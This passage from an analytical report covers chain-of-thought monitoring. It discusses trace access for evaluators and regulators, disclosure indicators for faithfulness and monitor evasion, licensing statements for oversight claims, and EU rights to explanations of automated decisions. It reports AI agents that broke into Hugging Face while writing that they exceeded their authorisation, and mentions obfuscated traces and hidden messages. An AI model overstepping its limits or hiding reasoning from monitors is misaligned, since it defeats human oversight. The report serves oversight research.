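| Contracted evaluator | Raw traces from closed models, on agreed terms | Can check | Can test if allowed to run the model | Can test if given actions and known cases |
| Regulator | What it has the power to demand | Can check with expert help | Can test if it obtains access to the model | Can test on the same condition |
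| Developer | Everything | Can check | Can test, within the limits of current methods | Can test for behaviour it knows about or can stage |

The doctor can look up whether the kidneys clear drug B. But the doctor would learn little by deleting the colleague's note and asking again only once. If the note raises the chance of answer C from 40% to 60%, the system will still answer C four times in ten without it.

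The software firm behind the hospital's application can run the question hundreds of times with and without the note and measure how the answers differ. The firm cannot reverse the trace's claim about drug B and let the model continue from there, because it has only an encrypted copy of the trace.

A university researcher can do that with an open-weight model, and can also read the model's activations. But the result would not show that the closed model in the hospital's product behaves the same way.

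Contracted evaluators can measure uplift on a closed model by giving a monitor the model's actions with and then without the raw traces. They depend on the developer for anything they want to run. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not run the research model.

A regulator in the European Union has stronger powers on paper. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the European Commission can demand any information it needs to assess whether the provider of a general-purpose model is complying. The Commission can also request access to the model, and its AI Office can order some companies to retain data. A national authority that cannot get information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. These provisions do not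 mention traces, but they are broad enough that a regulator could request traces and rerun the doctor's question, though it could not recover a trace that the developer had already deleted.

Outsiders need the developer's help to check whether its training graders ever received the trace, and even the developer cannot prove that a clean trace is complete.

### Raw traces for evaluators

Developers limit access mainly because rivals could train on the traces and because traces can contain dangerous information. Details of a model's architecture are also sensitive, and Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has warned of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks" from sharing them. To reduce these risks, they ask that access be limited to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company.

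Developers have already given METR access to internal models and their raw traces, on agreed terms, for a pilot risk assessment in February and March 2026. OpenAI later let METR and Redwood Research read the Hugging Face transcripts at its offices. Other companies' statements are weaker. Google DeepMind says it may grant access to raw traces if this is proportionate to a specific assurance objective. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment.

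The two completed cases show that developers who fear copying can still give a few people access under contract. However, the developer must agree to the terms and can decline to repeat the exercise. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

### Five things developers could disclose

Most outsiders will never see a raw trace from a leading closed model, so they depend on what developers publish. Davies and Bearman, in the November 2026 version of their report, propose five indicators, one for each condition that monitoring needs: the trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be readable by people, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the trace must provide information that the actions alone don't.

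| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Score out of 25 | Current disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces for qualified third parties, and design details they can validate | 22 for access, 17 for architecture | Partial for all three |
| Naturalness | An average legibility rating from 0 to 4, by type of task | 18 | Partial for all three |
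| Faithfulness | Results from tests that add cues, edit the trace and paraphrase it | 19 to 20 for each test | Partial for all three |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor | 19 | Partial for all three |
| Uplift | The monitor's results with the trace, the actions and both | 16 | Full for all three |

The researchers began with 21 candidates drawn from research papers, company disclosures and their own list of conditions. They scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it was, whether a validated method existed, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily a developer could collect it and how likely developers were to agree. They then chose the best candidate for each condition, which is why they included uplift even though it scored lower than some rejected candidates.

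The researchers made a few exceptions. Where two candidates tied, they took the more direct measure. They added architecture to access because a model might keep writing a trace that it no longer needs. They chose a set of tests for faithfulness because no single test detects all three problems: justifications written after the fact, text that only gives the model room to compute, and messages hidden in word choice.

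The scores are rough. One author assigned them and another reviewed them, with advice from about ten researchers, and only the values 1 and 5 are defined.

The method also excludes optimisation pressure on the trace, which the researchers call the best-documented cause of obfuscation. It got full marks for informativeness but was left out because it scored only 1 for external verification and 12 overall. That is defensible, because a developer's unsupported assurance about training is weak evidence. But a reader of the five indicators could see detection fall from one model to the next without learning that a grader had been reading the traces.

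Davies and Bearman conclude that no leading developer reports all five indicators, but that reporting the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each. Their audit shows only that developers can report something on every indicator, not that they can report the whole set to the proposed standard. Uplift is the only indicator that any of the three companies discloses in full. A "partial" mark typically means that the company covered a single method or subject, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

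Even full disclosure of uplift does not allow a fair comparison between companies, because they use different tasks and measures. Davies and Bearman complain about this but decline to prescribe specific tests, partly to keep developers from tuning their models to those tests and partly to let methods improve. A regulator that wanted to rank models would have to give up some of that flexibility.

Disclosure may also change less than its supporters hope. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor, and released it despite criticism that included questions from a US senator. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure alone may not be enough, and they want evaluators with deeper access to repeat the audit.

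### Marking what a claim rests on

Readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from a published score. Li and colleagues propose that every claim about overseeing a model through its trace include a "licensing statement", which sets out the conclusions the evidence permits. The statement names the property claimed, the models and cases covered, the material examined and the comparison used. It then lists every link between the model and the conclusion, and marks each as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed.

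If every necessary link is marked supported, the evidence justifies the conclusion. If any is marked unsupported, the evidence does not justify it. If none is marked unsupported but at least one is marked assumed, the conclusion is conditional, and the author should say how someone could test the assumption. A link marked unsupported may still exist, because the mark can mean that a test was inconclusive.

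OpenAI has said that its current trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face. This is a claim about detection, so it does not require the traces to be faithful in every respect. It requires the traces to contain signs of the behaviour and the monitor to notice them. A reader could mark the public evidence like this:

| Link | Public evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
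| The agents' behaviour showed in their raw traces | Outside investigators read the transcripts and found agents writing that they were exceeding their authorisation | Supported |
| The current monitor would have flagged those traces | OpenAI says it would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, but gives no false alarm rate | Assumed |
| Staff would have stopped the agents in time | Staff let the test continue after a different security tool raised an alert in June, and OpenAI has since tightened its rules | Assumed |

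The claim that the system would have caught the agents depends on the first two links. An evaluator could test the second link by mixing the July transcripts with harmless ones and running the monitor on all of them. The claim that monitoring would have prevented the breach also depends on the third link, which OpenAI could test with unannounced drills. Extending either claim to GPT-6 Astra would require new evidence for the first link, because the July traces came from other models.

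OpenAI may have tested the second link privately. If so, the mark would depend on who filled in the table, which is a weakness in the standard. Marks would be more useful to outsiders if they also recorded who ran the test and whether anyone else could repeat it. "Supported" also covers a wide range of evidence. In Li and colleagues' own example, a monitor earned the mark by classifying 22 cases correctly, although a rule that ignored the trace did equally well. They disclose this in the note beside the mark, so readers have to check the note as well.

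### Explanations for people affected by a decision

Two European laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, give people a right to some explanation of automated decisions. The right belongs to the person affected, such as a patient, and not to the doctor who reads the displayed reasoning.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can demand | Applies from |
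|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | In most permitted cases, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May 25, 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | At least the same decisions | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the likely consequences | May 25, 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026, but see below |

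The GDPR provisions probably do not apply if the doctor reads the recommendation and decides independently, but they could apply if the doctor simply follows the system. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it. It is uncertain whether courts would extend this to medical recommendations. The provisions apply much more clearly when an agent orders the drug without a doctor's approval, and the GDPR allows such decisions to use health data only under narrow conditions, such as explicit consent.

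Article 86 covers decisions people make with an AI system's help, but only for uses listed in an annex to the Act. The list includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare but not choosing a drug, even though software that does so may count as high-risk under the separate rules for medical devices. A patient whom a triage system sent to the back of the queue could therefore claim an explanation under Article 86, but a patient given the wrong drug probably could not.

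The date this right takes effect is also open to argument. The Act generally applies from August 2, 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date for this right. The amendments of July 2026 postponed most duties for the listed systems to December 2, 2027, but did not postpone Article 86, so on a plain reading the right already applies. However, they did postpone the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that none of them is legally high-risk until then. The amended text does not resolve the point. The plain reading seems slightly stronger, because Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in" the annex.

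National courts have already asked the EU's Court of Justice about Article 86. In one case, the question is whether a consumer can demand an explanation or the algorithm itself, according to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). In another, described by EU Law Radar, the question is whether an expert's verification of the system's result is enough. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May that neither case could succeed on Article 86 yet. The second question matters for reasoning traces because an expert who confirms that C was the right drug has shown that the answer was sound, but has not explained why the system chose it.

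### Whether displayed reasoning would be enough

The Court of Justice gave its most detailed answer on the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The firm that made the assessment told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, which contradicted the assessment.

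The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the complexity of the system does not excuse withholding it. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

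The judgment concerned a credit score, so applying it to language models takes some interpretation. A raw trace of several thousand words would probably not meet the standard, because it is too long and hard to follow. A reasoning summary has the right form, but it meets the standard only if it describes what the system did. If the summary of a loan decision cites the applicant's income when her postcode determined the outcome, it is no better than the "equal weighting" that the credit firm described. The experiments with hints show that such omissions are common enough for a company to need evidence before it offers a summary as an explanation.

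The Court's own suggestion is easier to defend. A lender could change the applicant's income, rerun the case many times and report how often the decision changed. Nobody would need to see or believe the trace, though it could still suggest which facts to test.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right either. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. If an agent ordered drug C by itself and the hospital could not explain the order, an authority could examine material that the patient never sees. The hospital might have only encrypted text to hand over, so the authority would also need the developer's cooperation.

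Article 86 requires less detail about the system's workings. A hospital could describe what the triage system recommended, how much weight staff gave it and which facts decided the patient's place in the queue. Displayed reasoning might help staff draft this account, but it would not show what role the system played in their decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would govern many fully automated decisions. The GDPR may change too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed GDPR amendments were still being negotiated when the AI Act's new dates took effect.

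### A private trace and a tested explanation

Monitors need the trace exactly as the model wrote it, while the patient needs something short and true. One proposal is for the developer to keep the raw trace private for monitoring and produce a separate explanation for users, which would be tested before anyone relied on it. The Frontier Model Forum's concern about pressure to tidy up published traces supports keeping the raw trace private. OpenAI's hidden trace and visible summary already resemble this arrangement, except that users have no evidence that anyone has tested the summary.

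In the doctor's case, a tested explanation might be that the system chose C in 60 of 100 runs, in 40 of 100 without the colleague's note, and in 10 of 100 when the kidney results were normal. Anyone with access to the same version of the model could repeat these experiments. The explanation would also show that the note influenced the choice, even though the trace never mentions it.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Telling a 60% rate from a 40% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 100 runs of each version of the prompt. If the prompt contains ten facts worth testing, one explanation requires 1,100 runs: 100 with the full prompt and 100 with each fact removed. A hospital could do this for a disputed decision or a random sample, but hardly for every question a doctor asks.

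Removing one fact at a time can also miss a real influence. Suppose the note and the kidney results would each be enough to make the system choose C. Removing either one alone would change nothing, so the explanation would wrongly list both as irrelevant. Removing the ten facts in pairs would reveal this, but testing all 45 pairs would take another 4,500 runs. The results would also show only how the system tends to behave, not what happened in the single run that harmed a patient.

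Someone has to choose which facts to test, and the software firm may not want to test its own instruction to prefer one supplier's drugs. The wording of the results also matters, because a model could turn them into a fluent case for C that seems to explain more than it does, like the one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

When the raw trace stays private, users and the businesses that serve them lose any clues in it and must trust whoever reads it. An evaluator with access to both the trace and the explanation could reduce that dependence by sampling cases, repeating some of the experiments and publishing how often the explanations left out an influence that the trace or the reruns revealed. Developers could start with decisions that people have a legal right to contest, where a wrong explanation does the most damage and 1,100 extra runs are easiest to justify.
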